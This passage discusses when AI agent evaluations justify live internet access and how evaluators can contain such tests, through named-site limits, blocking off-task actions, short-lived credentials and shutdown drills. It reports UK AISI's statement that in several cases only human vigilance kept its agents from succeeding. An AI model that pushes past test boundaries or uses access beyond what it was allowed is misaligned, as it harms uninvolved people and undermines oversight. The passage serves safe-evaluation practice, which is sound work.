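Live access carries a different kind of risk because it may harm people who never agreed to take part in the test. UK AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, kept its agents from succeeding. For a propensity evaluation, that risk is hard to justify when a simulation can reproduce the behaviour. Live access is easier to justify for capability evaluations that depend on services nobody can imitate well. After the incident, OpenAI said it wanted to keep the value of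 rigorous independent evaluation while improving how evaluators carry out risky tests.

An evaluator who allows live access can limit the agent to named sites, block actions outside the task as they happen, and record why a stored copy would not do. *Securing AI testing environments* adds that login credentials should expire quickly, and that operators should practise shutting a test down before they need to.
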